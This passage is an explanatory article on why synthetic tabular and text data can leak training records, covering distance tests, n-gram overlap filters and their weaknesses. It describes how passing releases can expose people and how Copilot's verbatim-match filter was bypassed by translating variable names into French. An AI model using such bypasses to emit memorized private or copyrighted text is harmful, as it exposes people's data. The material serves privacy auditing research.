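# Why synthetic data that looks unlike its training data can still reveal it

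## Copying, memorization and disclosure

Synthetic data are artificial records that stand in for real ones. A hospital, bank or statistics office fits a model, usually called a generator, to its real records and gives outsiders new records drawn from the model.

The simplest generators do little more than count. IndHist, which *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) tests alongside more complex generators, records how often each value occurs in each column of the training table. To make a synthetic row, it draws an age from the age counts, a birthplace from the birthplace counts and so on, ignoring any relations between columns. Other generators learn those relations as well. A Bayesian network draws each column conditional on certain others. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one producing rows and the other learning to distinguish them from real rows. Diffusion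 models such as TabDDPM start from random noise and remove it in steps until a row is left. For text, the generator is often a language model that the data owner has trained further on private documents.

Organisations make synthetic data because the real records are confidential. Statistics offices hold microdata (one row per person or household) that researchers want but the offices cannot simply publish. *An Energy-Driven Framework For Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (Massoli and Spagnuolo, 2026), from Italy's national statistics institute, traces the idea of a fully synthetic substitute to the statistician Donald Rubin in 1993. A later variant replaces only selected sensitive columns. Government bodies in the United States, Britain and Israel have begun to release census data with the help of generators, according to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*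 (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026), and commercial vendors sell the technique to insurers, banks and health companies.

Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, give the example of a hospital that wants outside researchers to study treatment outcomes. Synthetic records that only share the layout of the real ones would be enough for testing software, but the researchers need data that preserve the relation between treatment and outcome. The generator has to learn that relation from the real patients' records. So useful synthetic data always depend on the private records taken together, and the privacy question is largely how much they depend on any single record.

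The hospital can release the synthetic dataset or the generator itself. Ganev and De Cristofaro say that until about 2022 vendors mostly produced one synthetic dataset and threw the model away, whereas newer products let customers query the model, draw as many datasets as they like and ask for rows of a particular kind. The recipient of a dataset sees only a finite sample of what the generator can produce, while someone with access to the generator can keep drawing samples, steer it towards unusual people or, with the model's parameters, inspect it directly.

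### Three properties

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has argued that synthesis makes attacks on the data "virtually impossible", since the original observations "are simply no longer there". This argument conflates copying, memorization and disclosure.

Copying means that an output exactly or nearly matches a training record. Memorization means that including a particular record in the training data affected the model's behavior beyond what the other records would have taught it. Disclosure means that an outsider learns something about a person from the release.

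Copying does not prove memorization. Massoli and Spagnuolo point out that different people may share the same combination of values, so a synthetic row that exactly matches a real person's row may not depend on that person's data at all.

Disclosure can occur without memorization too. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, ran the same attacks on two groups of people from a US census extract, one whose records had trained the generator and one whose records had not. The attacker has the synthetic table and a person's other attributes, and guesses whether that person's income is high or low. Always guessing the more common answer scores 50 out of 100. Against Synthpop, a statistical generator, the attacks scored 73.7 on people in the training data and 72.1 on people outside it, a difference within sampling noise. They worked on both groups because income correlates with education, age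 and other attributes, and Synthpop preserved those correlations. Against TabDDPM, the attacks scored about the same on outsiders, 72.9, but 86.4 on people in the training data. Most of what an attacker learns from either synthetic table is about the population, but the extra 13.5 points against TabDDPM come from memorization.

### With and without the record

That comparison already uses the counterfactual idea behind memorization. Memorization of a record x in a training set D is the difference between the generator's distribution of possible outputs when it is trained on D and when it is trained on D without x.

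There are several ways to put a number on the difference. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, look at the probability that the generator gives to x itself:

score(x) = log P(x | D) − log P(x | D without x)

Here P averages over the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. A score of 0 means that removing x from the training data does not change the probability of x, and a score of 10 means that x is about 22,000 times as probable when it is in the training data. In one of their experiments, a neural network trained on images of handwritten digits gave one image a log-probability of about −178 when the image was absent from training and about −97 when it was present. Including the image made its log-probability typical for that digit, when it would otherwise have been a far outlier. This happened even though the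 model did not show the usual sign of overfitting, a gap between training and test losses.

For language models, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compare accuracy instead. They measure how well models trained on a document predict its next word, then subtract how well models not trained on it do. They trained 400 models on each text collection, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. Both groups learn the same grammar, facts and formats from the other documents. As *TRAP* (2026) explains, whatever a model would have learned about the document from the rest of the data cancels in the subtraction, leaving the effect of training on that document.

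Memorization in this sense is a matter of degree. Van den Burg and Williams note that removing one observation barely changes a fitted normal distribution unless the observation is an outlier. They do not say what counts as a high score. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), which adopts the definition of Zhang and colleagues, likewise requires only that the difference be large.

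A calculation with IndHist shows that a record can have a high memorization score even when the model almost never copies it. Suppose a table holds 1,000 patients and ten columns, and exactly one patient was born in Iceland. Each of her nine other values is shared by a fifth of the patients. IndHist then writes "Iceland" into one synthetic row in 1,000 on average, and a release of 1,000 rows has about a 63% chance of containing it at least once. If her record is deleted and IndHist is trained again, that chance drops to zero, so the score defined above is infinite for her. Yet a full copy of her row appears only about once in two billion rows. IndHist, a table of counts, has not memorized her record in the ordinary sense, but its output depends on it. An outsider who knows that she is the hospital's only patient born in Iceland can infer from the word "Iceland" in the output that she was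 in the table. The form of release also matters, because a recipient of ten rows has a 1% chance of seeing "Iceland", whereas a recipient of the generator can keep drawing rows until it appears.

This means nobody can tell from a synthetic file alone whether its generator memorized training data, because the same file could come from a generator that depended heavily on one patient or from one that did not. Ganev and De Cristofaro contrast similarity metrics, which treat privacy as a property of the output, with differential privacy, which treats it as a property of the computation. Differential privacy formally limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output.

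Copying and memorization therefore vary separately, which gives four cases.

| | The generator depends on the record | The generator would do the same without the record |
|---|---|---|
| **Output resembles a training record** | A synthetic clinic letter repeats one patient's account of falling off a ladder, word for word | A synthetic clinic letter ends with "Please do not hesitate to contact us", as thousands of real letters do |
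| **Output resembles no training record** | A synthetic patient comes from Iceland, like exactly one real patient, and has nothing else in common with her | A synthetic 54-year-old with high blood pressure is close to no real patient, and no single patient made him more likely |

Zhang and colleagues found that near-identical news articles announcing new stock options, with only the company and the figures changed, scored about 0.04, while an unusual announcement written entirely in capitals scored 0.65. As with a stock phrase, the models could write any one of the stock-option articles nearly as well without having seen it.

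Like stock phrases, personal details in synthetic text can match a real document without having been copied from it. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on half of a collection of financial documents, generated synthetic ones, and searched them for names, numbers and other identifiers that occurred in only one original document. They found 763, of which 492 were in the training half and 271 in the other half. They call the 271 phantom disclosures. A model that has learned the format of phone numbers, for example, will sometimes generate a real one by chance. Since the two halves were about equal in size, a similar number of the 492 were probably phantoms too, which leaves roughly 220 attributable to training.

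Yao and colleagues report a real case like that of the Icelandic patient. Only one person in their census extract has "Holland-Netherlands" as native country. Of the CTGAN models trained with that person's record, 92% produced synthetic data containing the value, while none of the models trained without it did. The synthetic rows with the value were not the closest ones to the person's real row, and every dataset in the experiment passed the distance tests.

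### The inference from low similarity

Developers who rely on similarity checks reason, usually without spelling it out, as follows:

1. A generator that has memorized a record emits near-copies of it.
2. The similarity check would find those near-copies.
3. The check found no near-copies.
4. Therefore the generator memorized nothing.
5. Therefore the release is private.

If 1, 2 and 3 are all true, so is 4. The step to 5 requires the further assumption that a release can harm people's privacy only through memorization.

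Experiments that train generators with and without a chosen record provide a counterexample to premise 1. For the census respondent from the Netherlands, the models produced one telling value but no near-copy. Premise 1 does hold in some cases. When Golob and colleagues applied a crude lookup attack that involved no learning, TabDDPM was the riskiest synthesizer, which they attribute to copied records. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) uses a simulation to distinguish near-exact memorization, where synthetic points almost coincide with the training records they derive from, from approximate and diffuse memorization, where the points lie progressively further away. Premise 1 describes the near-exact case.

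Planting copies in synthetic data tests whether a similarity check can detect them. Van den Burg and Williams note that shifting a training image by a few pixels is enough to fool a nearest-neighbour comparison based on ordinary Euclidean distance. For tabular data, Ganev and De Cristofaro take ten training points, copy the three outliers with small changes, and add 70 copies of the point (0, 0). The result passes all three of the common similarity tests, partly because the distance tests use the 5th percentile of the distances between synthetic and training rows, and only three of the 73 rows fall below it. In text, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues blocked language models from producing any ten-token sequence on a list drawn from their training data (*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). The models still reproduced training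 passages with altered spelling, spacing or punctuation, which a search for exact matches would miss.

A developer's reported score, such as the distance to closest record (how far a synthetic row lies from its nearest training row), is direct evidence only for premise 3. It also describes a single dataset. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that test results can vary widely between repeated samples from one trained model, so where outsiders can query the generator, a pass is weak evidence about rows that nobody has drawn yet.

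Membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to guess from the release whether a given record was in the training data, test statement 4 without relying on the first three. A successful attack refutes the statement, while a failed attack is weaker evidence in its favour. Massoli and Spagnuolo found that attacks on their own synthetic data did about as well as chance, but they note that this does not rule out disclosure through other attacks or to better-informed attackers. Van den Burg and Williams tested the link between statements 3 and 4 as a whole. For a model trained on photographs of faces, they compared each training image's memorization score with a nearest-neighbour ratio like those used in similarity checks, and found no strong correlation.

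Researchers disagree about statement 5 because they define privacy harm differently. Some do not regard an inference from population patterns as a violation, since preventing it would make the synthetic data useless. Ganev and De Cristofaro similarly count only what a release reveals about people because their records were included. On that view, a generator that has truly memorized nothing is close to safe, and the argument fails in its first two premises. Golob and colleagues answer that what an attacker learns harms a person whether or not that person was in the data, so a release like Synthpop's can expose people even if statement 4 is true. Under British and EU data protection law, regulators and legal commentators presume that synthetic data made from real patient records are personal data unless someone shows that the risk of identification is remote, according to DARE UK's *Are synthetic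 health data ‘personal data’?*, which the British medicines regulator commissioned.

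## Distance tests for tabular records

A similarity check on tables needs a rule for the distance between two rows. The usual rule, according to Yao and colleagues, adds the Euclidean distance over the numerical columns to the number of categorical columns in which the rows differ. Some developers instead bin the numerical values and count the columns that differ, which gives the Hamming distance. Under either rule, a mismatch in a categorical column adds the same amount whether the value is common or rare. Matching the only census respondent with the value "Holland-Netherlands" on that value brings a synthetic row no closer to that person than matching the person's sex.

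### Three measures

Write d(s, t) for the distance between a synthetic row s and a training row t. The distance to closest record (DCR) of s is then:

DCR(s) = the smallest d(s, t) over all training rows t

The nearest neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) divides that distance by the distance to the next-nearest training row:

NNDR(s) = d(s, t₁) / d(s, t₂), where t₁ is the nearest training row and t₂ the second nearest

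The identical match share (IMS) is a single number for the whole synthetic dataset:

IMS = (synthetic rows identical to some training row) / (all synthetic rows)

Developers use the ratio because a synthetic row at a given distance from a real record can reveal more about an unusual person than about a typical one. MOSTLY AI, an Austrian vendor of synthetic data, illustrated this in a 2020 blog post with an imaginary man who is 87 years old, has eight children and stands 212 cm tall. Changing his height by a few centimetres does little to protect his privacy. The altered row might lie at distance 1 from his real record and at distance 10 from the next most similar person, which gives a ratio of 0.1. A synthetic row that resembles a more typical person may lie at distance 1 from several training rows, which gives a ratio of 1. A low ratio means that a synthetic row is much closer to one real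 person than to anyone else.

Developers normally measure the distance from each synthetic row to the nearest training row. In *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021) instead measure from each real patient to the nearest synthetic row. The direction matters when a release contains a few near-copies. In the usual direction, adding synthetic rows that are far from every training row makes the near-copies a smaller share of the distances. In the reverse direction, adding synthetic rows cannot increase any patient's distance.

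### The pass rule

A distance means little on its own, because real people resemble one another too. The usual test therefore uses a holdout set, real records kept out of training, as a baseline. The holdout rows show how close new people from the same population come to the training data. MOSTLY AI reasons that if synthetic rows come no closer than that, the generator has learned general patterns and not individual records. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, set out the procedure that vendors follow:

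1. Split the real records at random into a training set and a holdout set of equal size, and train the generator on the training set only.
2. Compute the DCR of every synthetic row and take the 5th percentile, the value that separates the closest 5% from the rest.
3. Compute the distance from every holdout row to its nearest training row, and take the 5th percentile again.
4. Pass the DCR test if the synthetic 5th percentile is no smaller than the holdout one.
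5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the ratios, for the NNDR test.
6. Pass the IMS test if the share of synthetic rows that match a training row exactly is no larger than the share of holdout rows that do.

If all three tests pass, the developer treats the dataset as private.

Suppose a hospital produces 100 synthetic rows and measures distance by counting the attributes that differ. Four of the rows are copies of training rows with one attribute changed, so their DCR is 1. The other 96 have a DCR of 3. The 5th percentile of the holdout distances is 2.

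The synthetic distances are four 1s and ninety-six 3s. The 5th percentile of 100 values is the fifth smallest, which is 3, and since 3 is more than 2, the DCR test passes. The IMS test passes because none of the 100 rows matches a training row exactly, and no holdout share can be lower than zero. For the NNDR test, suppose the second-nearest training row is at distance 5 for the four near-copies and at distance 4 for the others. The ratios are then 0.2 for the near-copies and 0.75 for the rest, so the 5th percentile is 0.75, and the test passes if the holdout figure is, say, 0.6.

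The hospital can now release four patients' records with only one attribute changed in each. A fifth near-copy would lower the fifth-smallest distance to 1, and the release would fail the test. With software that interpolates between ranks, as NumPy does by default, it would fail only at the sixth near-copy. Larger releases can contain more near-copies. Among 10,000 rows, 499 could be near-copies without changing the result.

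### DCR as a score

Many researchers skip the pass/fail test and report the mean DCR of the synthetic rows, assuming that a larger mean is safer. Yao and colleagues note that this is common in papers that compare diffusion models. The mean has no pass mark, and a few close rows barely change it. In the hospital example, the mean is (4 × 1 + 96 × 3) / 100 = 2.92, compared with 3.00 if there were no near-copies. A release whose rows all lie at distance 2 contains no near-copies, but with a mean of 2.00 it would rank as less private than the hospital release.

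Some papers use the name DCR for other quantities, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. The *DCRBaselineProtection* metric in SDV, an open-source toolkit from the vendor DataCebo, takes the median distance from a synthetic row to its closest real row. It divides this by the same median for rows drawn at random from the range of the real data, and caps the score at 1. In the hospital example the median distance is 3, and it would still be 3 if 49 of the 100 synthetic rows were near-copies of real ones.

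*Creation begins with understanding* (2026) defines DCR as the share of synthetic rows whose nearest real row is in the training set rather than the test set, so a low figure is good. It then subtracts the share expected by chance, which is 90% when the training set is nine times as large as the test set, and sets any negative result to zero. Suppose the hospital's training and test sets are equally large, the 96 ordinary rows split evenly between them, and the four near-copies are nearest to training rows. The share is then 52%. With only 100 rows, chance moves the figure by about five points, so this result would not stand out from the expected 50%.

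*Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) also uses a mean distance, divided by the average distance between neighbouring original records. To make up for the weakness of a mean, it adds a count of the synthetic rows within 0.01 of an original. Its distances cover only numerical columns, so that count would include the hospital's four near-copies if the changed attribute were categorical.

### Who relies on the tests

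Ganev and De Cristofaro examined the public claims of twelve synthetic data vendors, including Hazy, where Ganev worked at the time. Seven of the twelve used DCR, five used IMS and three used NNDR. Three used a similarity filter, which deletes synthetic rows that match or come too close to a training row. Eleven claimed that their products comply with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, although there is no standard for establishing this for synthetic data. Seven could train generators with differential privacy, and the other five relied on the distance measures or filters alone.

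Vendors, researchers and public bodies all use distance tests. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) list diffusion and language-model generators, published at leading machine-learning conferences, whose privacy claims are supported only by distance to closest record (DCR). They also note that the European Commission used such tests on synthetic data made from cancer patients' records.

Mendelevitch and Lesh, writing at the medical-data vendor Syntegra, made a narrower claim for DCR. They divided privacy checks into "disclosure metrics", which simulate attacks, and "copy protection metrics", which show that the generator has not copied real records into the output. They put DCR in the second group. They judged it from the whole distribution of distances, so four values near zero would be visible in their plots. They warned that a distance of zero can be harmless. Three attributes with two values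 each allow only eight different rows, so any larger dataset must contain duplicates. They therefore counted an exact match as high-risk only if five or fewer real patients shared that combination of values, and called a release low-risk if such rows made up less than 1% of the real dataset.

After Ganev and De Cristofaro sent their findings to the two main companies that used the tests, one stopped offering filters alongside differentially private training, and the other added differentially private training and revised its marketing. Version 1.1.4 of MOSTLY AI's *mostlyai-qa*, an open-source checker, no longer lists the NNDR or the 5th-percentile test among its outputs. It reports identical matches, average distances to training and holdout rows, and the share of synthetic rows nearer to training than to holdout rows, which should not be significantly above 50%.

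NVIDIA, which bought the vendor Gretel in 2025, leaves DCR out of the privacy score in its *Evaluation Report*. The score averages the results of two kinds of simulated attack, one on membership and one on unknown attributes. Gretel's researchers had argued for such a change in *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), writing that simulated attacks measure directly what DCR and NNDR measure indirectly. The membership attack they describe still uses distance, but the attacker starts from a real person's record and guesses that the person was in the training data if some synthetic row lies close enough. The tester then checks the guesses against people who were left out of the training data.

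DCR is still in common use. Clearbox's vendor documentation, *Privacy evaluation*, recommends simulated attacks but also offers DCR. The September 2026 version of an R package manual, *Disclosure Risk and Data Utility Metrics for Synthetic and Anonymized Data*, lists all three distance measures as privacy metrics.

### Objections to the tests

A security claim normally specifies what an attacker knows and can do. Ganev and De Cristofaro object that the distance tests specify neither. Because any dataset that passes counts as safe, the tests in effect allow an outsider to request any number of datasets, edit them and resubmit them. The scores are calculated exactly from the training data, so they can leak information too. Ganev and De Cristofaro built attacks that recover training records by querying these scores.

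They also object that the tests use averages and percentiles, while privacy failures affect particular people, often the most unusual ones. *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (2026) tested this with a different distance check, one that estimates the share of leaked records and allows up to a set tolerance. The experiment used a release that exposed every training record of a rare class, 3% of the table, and no others. An attacker using distances could find all 741 exposed records in a bank marketing dataset and all 1,678 in a diabetes dataset. With a tolerance of 5%, the check passed this release on all five data splits reserved for the final test. With a tolerance of 2% or 3%, it failed the release on all five. A check on the whole table can therefore pass while a group smaller than the tolerance is completely exposed, and the 5th-percentile rule has the same weakness.

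The tests evaluate one dataset, not the process that produced it, so the result also depends on the particular sample. To measure how much, Ganev and De Cristofaro drew training and holdout points from a two-dimensional bell curve, then used a generator that draws fresh points from the same curve without using the training data. This generator cannot leak anything about a training point, so a good test should pass it nearly every time. Only 274 of the 1,000 datasets it produced passed all three tests. All 1,000 passed the IMS test, 48% passed the DCR test and 38% passed the NNDR test.

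The DCR result is about what one should expect, because synthetic and holdout points come from the same distribution. The 5th percentiles of their distances differ only by chance, and either may be smaller. When Ganev and De Cristofaro instead kept one synthetic dataset fixed and split the real data at random 1,000 times, the dataset passed on 380 of the splits. A developer who discards failures and samples again from the same program would need fewer than four attempts on average to get a pass.

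The choice of distance can also move results toward a pass. On a 25-dimensional version of the data, the DCR and NNDR tests averaged about 0.65 with Euclidean distance, where 1 is a pass. After binning the values and switching to Hamming distance, they averaged close to 1 for most numbers of bins. Hamming distance treats two close values as entirely different if they fall on either side of a bin boundary, so near-copies look further away than they are.

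### Three unsafe releases that pass

Ganev and De Cristofaro also constructed releases that expose real people and still satisfy the rules.

In the simplest counterexample, the "synthetic" dataset is an exact copy of the holdout set. The synthetic-to-training and holdout-to-training distances are then identical, so every test passes with a tie, even though the release publishes half of the real records. The procedure never measures how close a synthetic row comes to a holdout row. Checking the share of rows nearer to training than to holdout data does not help, because that share would be zero, the best possible result. An ordinary generator never sees the holdout set, so this would not happen by accident, but it shows that the tests protect at most the people in the training half.

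The next release is a larger version of the ten-point example. The training set has 1,000 points, including 108 outliers. The release contains all 108, each moved by a tiny amount, plus the point (0, 0) repeated 5,000 times. The near-copies make up only about 2% of the rows, and all three tests pass, even though the outliers would be obvious in a plot of the release.

In the third case, the similarity filter itself leaked information about the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro sampled 100,000 datasets from the program that had never seen the training data, used the filter to remove every point too close to a training point, and kept the datasets that passed all three tests. The remaining points, plotted together, covered the plane except for small holes, and each hole in a sparse region marked a training outlier. The output contained no information about the training data before filtering.

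This attack becomes harder as the number of columns grows, because searching the whole space takes far more samples. Within 12 hours it found 84% of the outliers in three dimensions but only 1% in four. An attacker targeting a particular person can avoid the search by asking the generator for rows that match that person in every column but one. This let Ganev and De Cristofaro surround a target point in more than 100 dimensions within seconds. MOSTLY AI had warned of the same problem in 2020, when it advised against deleting identical matches because a record's absence from a large enough synthetic dataset would reveal that it was in the training data.

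The first two releases refute the general claim that a dataset which passes the tests is anonymous. They are artificial, though, and a defender of the tests can fairly reply that no real generator behaves like that. They don't show whether ordinary generators leak while passing, but Yao and colleagues found that many do. The filter case is closer to practice, since three of the twelve vendors sold such filters.

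### Why developers use them anyway

Distance tests are used mainly because they take less computation than stronger tests. MOSTLY AI described a more demanding test, developed by the Austrian research centre SBA Research, in which the tester generates synthetic data with and without one person's record and checks whether predictions about that person change. The company said this took too much computation to repeat for every dataset a customer generates, and ran the three distance tests automatically instead. Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 generators to prepare their attack on each target record, while the example report in MOSTLY AI's open-source checker takes about 30 seconds.

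The tests are also easy to explain. A data protection officer without statistical training can understand that synthetic records should be no closer to the training patients' records than new patients' records would be. Steier and colleagues call DCR quantitative and easy to interpret. Ganev and De Cristofaro accept that the scores serve this purpose, and write that if a vendor withheld them, customers would have to rely on its word.

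Distance tests do catch gross copying. If all 100 of the hospital's rows were training rows with one attribute changed, the 5th percentile would be 1 and the release would fail. The tests would therefore expose a faulty program that writes out lightly edited training data before anyone published its output. Yao and colleagues agree that distance tests detect the most severe failures, such as synthetic data that consist mostly of copies. Failing a test narrowly is much weaker evidence of a problem, given how often the harmless bell-curve program failed.

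The two sides partly disagree about what passing the tests establishes. MOSTLY AI's post requires a dataset to pass all three tests before it counts as anonymous, which on its face makes passing necessary but not sufficient, and the company also relied on the outside assessment of its system. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that vendors in practice treat passing as sufficient, since they release datasets that pass and several had no other safeguard. They add that the tests start from the hypothesis that privacy is preserved and look for evidence against it, so finding none does not show that the hypothesis is true.

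## Overlap checks for synthetic text

A synthetic clinic letter has no columns, so the distance rules for tables do not apply to it. Developers instead measure how much wording a synthetic text shares with real ones. They treat low overlap, like large distances in tables, as a sign that the synthetic data does not reveal its training data.

### What the measures count

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word pieces that language models process). N-gram overlap is the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in another text or collection. The longest shared run is the longest unbroken sequence found in both texts. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) divides the length of this run by the length of the shorter text, then compares the result with a threshold to get a yes-or-no answer.

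Jaccard overlap compares the sets of n-grams in two texts:

Jaccard(A, B) = (distinct n-grams in both A and B) / (distinct n-grams in A or B or both)

Researchers in machine translation developed BLEU to compare a program's translation with a human one. Applied to synthetic text, it combines the overlap at four lengths:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the synthetic text's n-grams that occur in the real text, and b lowers the score of a synthetic text that is shorter than the real one. Some papers give BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. In its simplest form, it divides the length of that series by the length of the real text.

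Embedding similarity compares the meanings of texts rather than their exact wording. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. BERTScore compares embeddings of individual words, matching each word with the closest one in the other text.

### Replacing every tenth word

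Suppose a 100-word passage from a patient's letter contains no repeated words, and we replace every tenth word with one that doesn't appear in the passage. The original has 91 ten-word sequences (words 1 to 10, 2 to 11, and so on up to 91 to 100). Each includes exactly one replaced word, so none remains intact. But the other 90 words are still in place, and the patient's doctor would recognize the letter at once.

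| Measure | Result after replacing every tenth word | An edit that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 of 91 | One change in every ten words |
| Longest shared run | 9 words | Evenly spaced changes |
| Jaccard overlap of single words | 0.82 | Adding a lot of new text around the copy |
| BLEU | 0.75 | Synonyms every few words |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | Moving sentences around |
| Embedding similarity | Depends on which words change | Keeping one person's detail in a letter about something else |

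The BLEU figure comes from p₁ = 90/100, p₂ = 80/99, p₃ = 70/98 and p₄ = 60/97. Each measure is sensitive to different edits. If an editor swaps the two halves of the passage, 82 of the 91 ten-word sequences survive, but ROUGE-L drops to 0.5. If a generator copies the whole passage into an otherwise new 1,000-word letter, the Jaccard overlap of ten-word sequences is only 0.09, because the new text adds 900 sequences to the denominator.

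### The ten-token filter

Ippolito and colleagues forced language models to make almost exactly this edit. Their filter blocked every ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, a public text collection of about 800 gigabytes. A model had to choose another token whenever its first choice would have completed a blocked sequence.

The filter was tested on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. Each model was given the first 50 tokens of 30,000 training passages, and the next 50 tokens it generated were compared with the original. Without the filter, the largest model reproduced more than 12,000 of the continuations exactly. With it, the model reproduced four, all of which occurred too rarely in the Pile to be on the filter's list.

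Most continuations, however, needed changes to fewer than five of their 50 tokens to get past the filter, and some were close copies with one new token after every ten. Many of these copies were lists of numbers. In 0.16% of cases, the filtered text was noticeably closer to the original than the unfiltered text was.

GitHub's code assistant Copilot had a filter of the same kind, which blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues got around it by giving Copilot the start of a well-known function with the variable names translated into French. Copilot completed the function with French names throughout, and the filter found no match, although the algorithm was the same line by line.

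To count such cases, they called a continuation approximately memorized if its BLEU score against the true continuation was above 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples. Under this definition, the share of memorized passages was up to twice the share under exact matching. The passage with every tenth word replaced scores 0.753, so it barely qualifies. With every ninth word replaced, it would score 0.72 and count as new text.

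Ippolito and colleagues warned that they had seen clear copying below the 0.75 threshold and were not sure a human judge would agree with every case above it. They still considered exact matching useful as a quick test for obvious memorization.

Later experiments have also found that exact copying can fall much faster than near-copying. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tested a method for suppressing memorized text on Pythia, another family of open models. Exact reproduction fell from 46% to 9%, while the share of outputs only approximately memorized fell from 42% to 34%. At a weak setting, the share of outputs close in meaning to the original but not exact copies rose from 31% to 36%. *Retracing the Past* (2025) examined near-verbatim outputs and found that names, dates and even bullet points often changed little.

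### Near-duplicates in the training data

Small edits also matter in the training data. Models are more likely to memorize text that occurs many times, so developers often delete exact repeats before training. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested whether slightly different versions of a passage still make each other more likely to be memorized.

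The researchers generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and added each one, along with nine variants of it, to a collection of books. They continued training an existing model on the books and measured how well an attacker could tell the planted passages from similar ones that were not added. They then calculated how many exact copies would have made the attack equally successful. A variant gets a value of 1 if it has as much effect as an exact copy and 0 if it has no effect.

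Variants with 10 of their 100 tokens replaced scored between 0.60 and 0.65 in the reported models, so two such variants strengthened memorization more than one exact copy did. With half the tokens replaced, variants still scored between 0.13 and 0.19. An earlier version of the work, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), also tested replacements spread evenly across the passage, much like the change to every tenth word. For up to eight replacements, the model memorized the passage about as well as when the replaced tokens were in random positions.

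Hospital records contain many such variants because clinicians often paste the previous note and change the date and a few measurements. A data owner who removes exact repeats may think a patient's history occurs once in the training data when the model has in effect seen it several times. The common practice of deleting repeated sequences of 50 tokens left many near-copies in the large web collection that Shilov and colleagues examined. For passages with about 1,000 exact copies, some 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits remained.

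The same experiments give some support to overlap measures. Paraphrases written by other language models had weak effects, between 0.13 and 0.34, and those that shared more four-token sequences with the original had larger effects. Replacing 15 tokens at random garbles the meaning, but it left a stronger effect (0.43) than any of the paraphrases. The models apparently retained wording more than meaning, so counting short shared sequences is a roughly suitable check. Shilov and colleagues caution that their models were small and that they only continued training existing ones, so larger models trained from scratch might retain more of the meaning.

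### Leaks that share no wording

Suppose a real letter contains the sentence "She alone survived the coach crash" and a synthetic one contains "Everyone else on the bus died". The sentences share only the word "the", so BLEU and the overlap of sequences of two or more words are both zero. But anyone who knows about the crash can work out who the synthetic letter describes.

*FictionalQA* (2025) tests whether a model can answer questions about facts it has seen only in training documents, and separately whether it can continue those documents word for word. Models very often learned the facts without memorizing any of the text that contained them. This test requires querying the model, whereas someone who has only a synthetic dataset can find a learned fact only if it appears in the data. Some researchers plant made-up facts in the training documents and look for them in the released text.

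Embedding similarity can show that the two crash sentences are related if a developer compares the letters sentence by sentence, but one sentence has little effect on the score for a two-page letter. Two letters about back pain will also score as similar even if they concern different patients and share no private details, so a high score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated letters are.

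*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* lists two alternatives. A keyword test reports a match if a word from a prepared list occurs in both the output and a training text. This would catch "Iceland" in a synthetic letter if somebody had put it on the list. The second test uses a language model to judge whether one text rewords or summarizes another. That could catch the crash sentences, but the result depends on how accurately the model judges, and the developer must choose which of the many possible pairs of texts to submit.

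### Shared wording that leaks nothing

Overlap checks also raise false alarms on stock text, such as the courtesies that end clinic letters, the long official names of laws, and the headings on forms. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) had to exclude outputs that were only loops of symbols, such as a vertical bar on every line. These outputs had no content, but they counted as reproduced text because they matched the empty tables found in every training collection.

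Ippolito and colleagues set n to ten tokens because shorter sequences are often ordinary phrases, and a filter that checked only much longer ones would miss distinctive passages. Even at ten, their filter blocked part of the name of a US pensions law. This trade-off also depends on the language. GPT-Neo's token list was built for English, so it splits words in other languages into more pieces, and ten tokens may cover only two or three words. In a set of Russian reference texts, 43% of the ten-token sequences were on the blocked list, compared with 1% to 5% in most of the English sets.

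Looser measures catch more near-copies but also produce more false matches between texts that share a template. Shilov and colleagues point to the Wikipedia articles on French communes, which have nearly the same text with the name and a few facts changed. An article about an invented commune could score as a near-copy of many real ones without depending on any of them, like the stock-option announcements that Zhang and colleagues studied.

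Overlap scores are easier to interpret with a baseline. *Apertus* (2025) reports a ROUGE-L of about 0.18 between its open models' continuations and the true ones, about the same as the score for unrelated books. Without that baseline, a reader might think the models had reproduced almost a fifth of the text. The comparison supports the paper's conclusion about word-for-word recall, but it does not test whether the models learned facts from the same passages.

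Another remedy is to ignore wording that many documents share. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a definition under which a string is memorized only if it occurs in at most k training examples and a suitable prompt makes the model produce it. A small k excludes common phrases such as "Please do not hesitate to contact us", but a sentence from one patient's letter can still count as memorized.

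### Three audits of sensitive text

Van Velzen, van der Willigen and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-, linguistic-, and information-preserving synthesis of clinical documentation through generative agents*, explicitly made the inference from low overlap. They had 13 Dutch physiotherapy records of patients with low back pain, with names and other identifiers removed. Two AI agents, one supervising and one writing, produced 20 synthetic records and could consult the real ones as examples.

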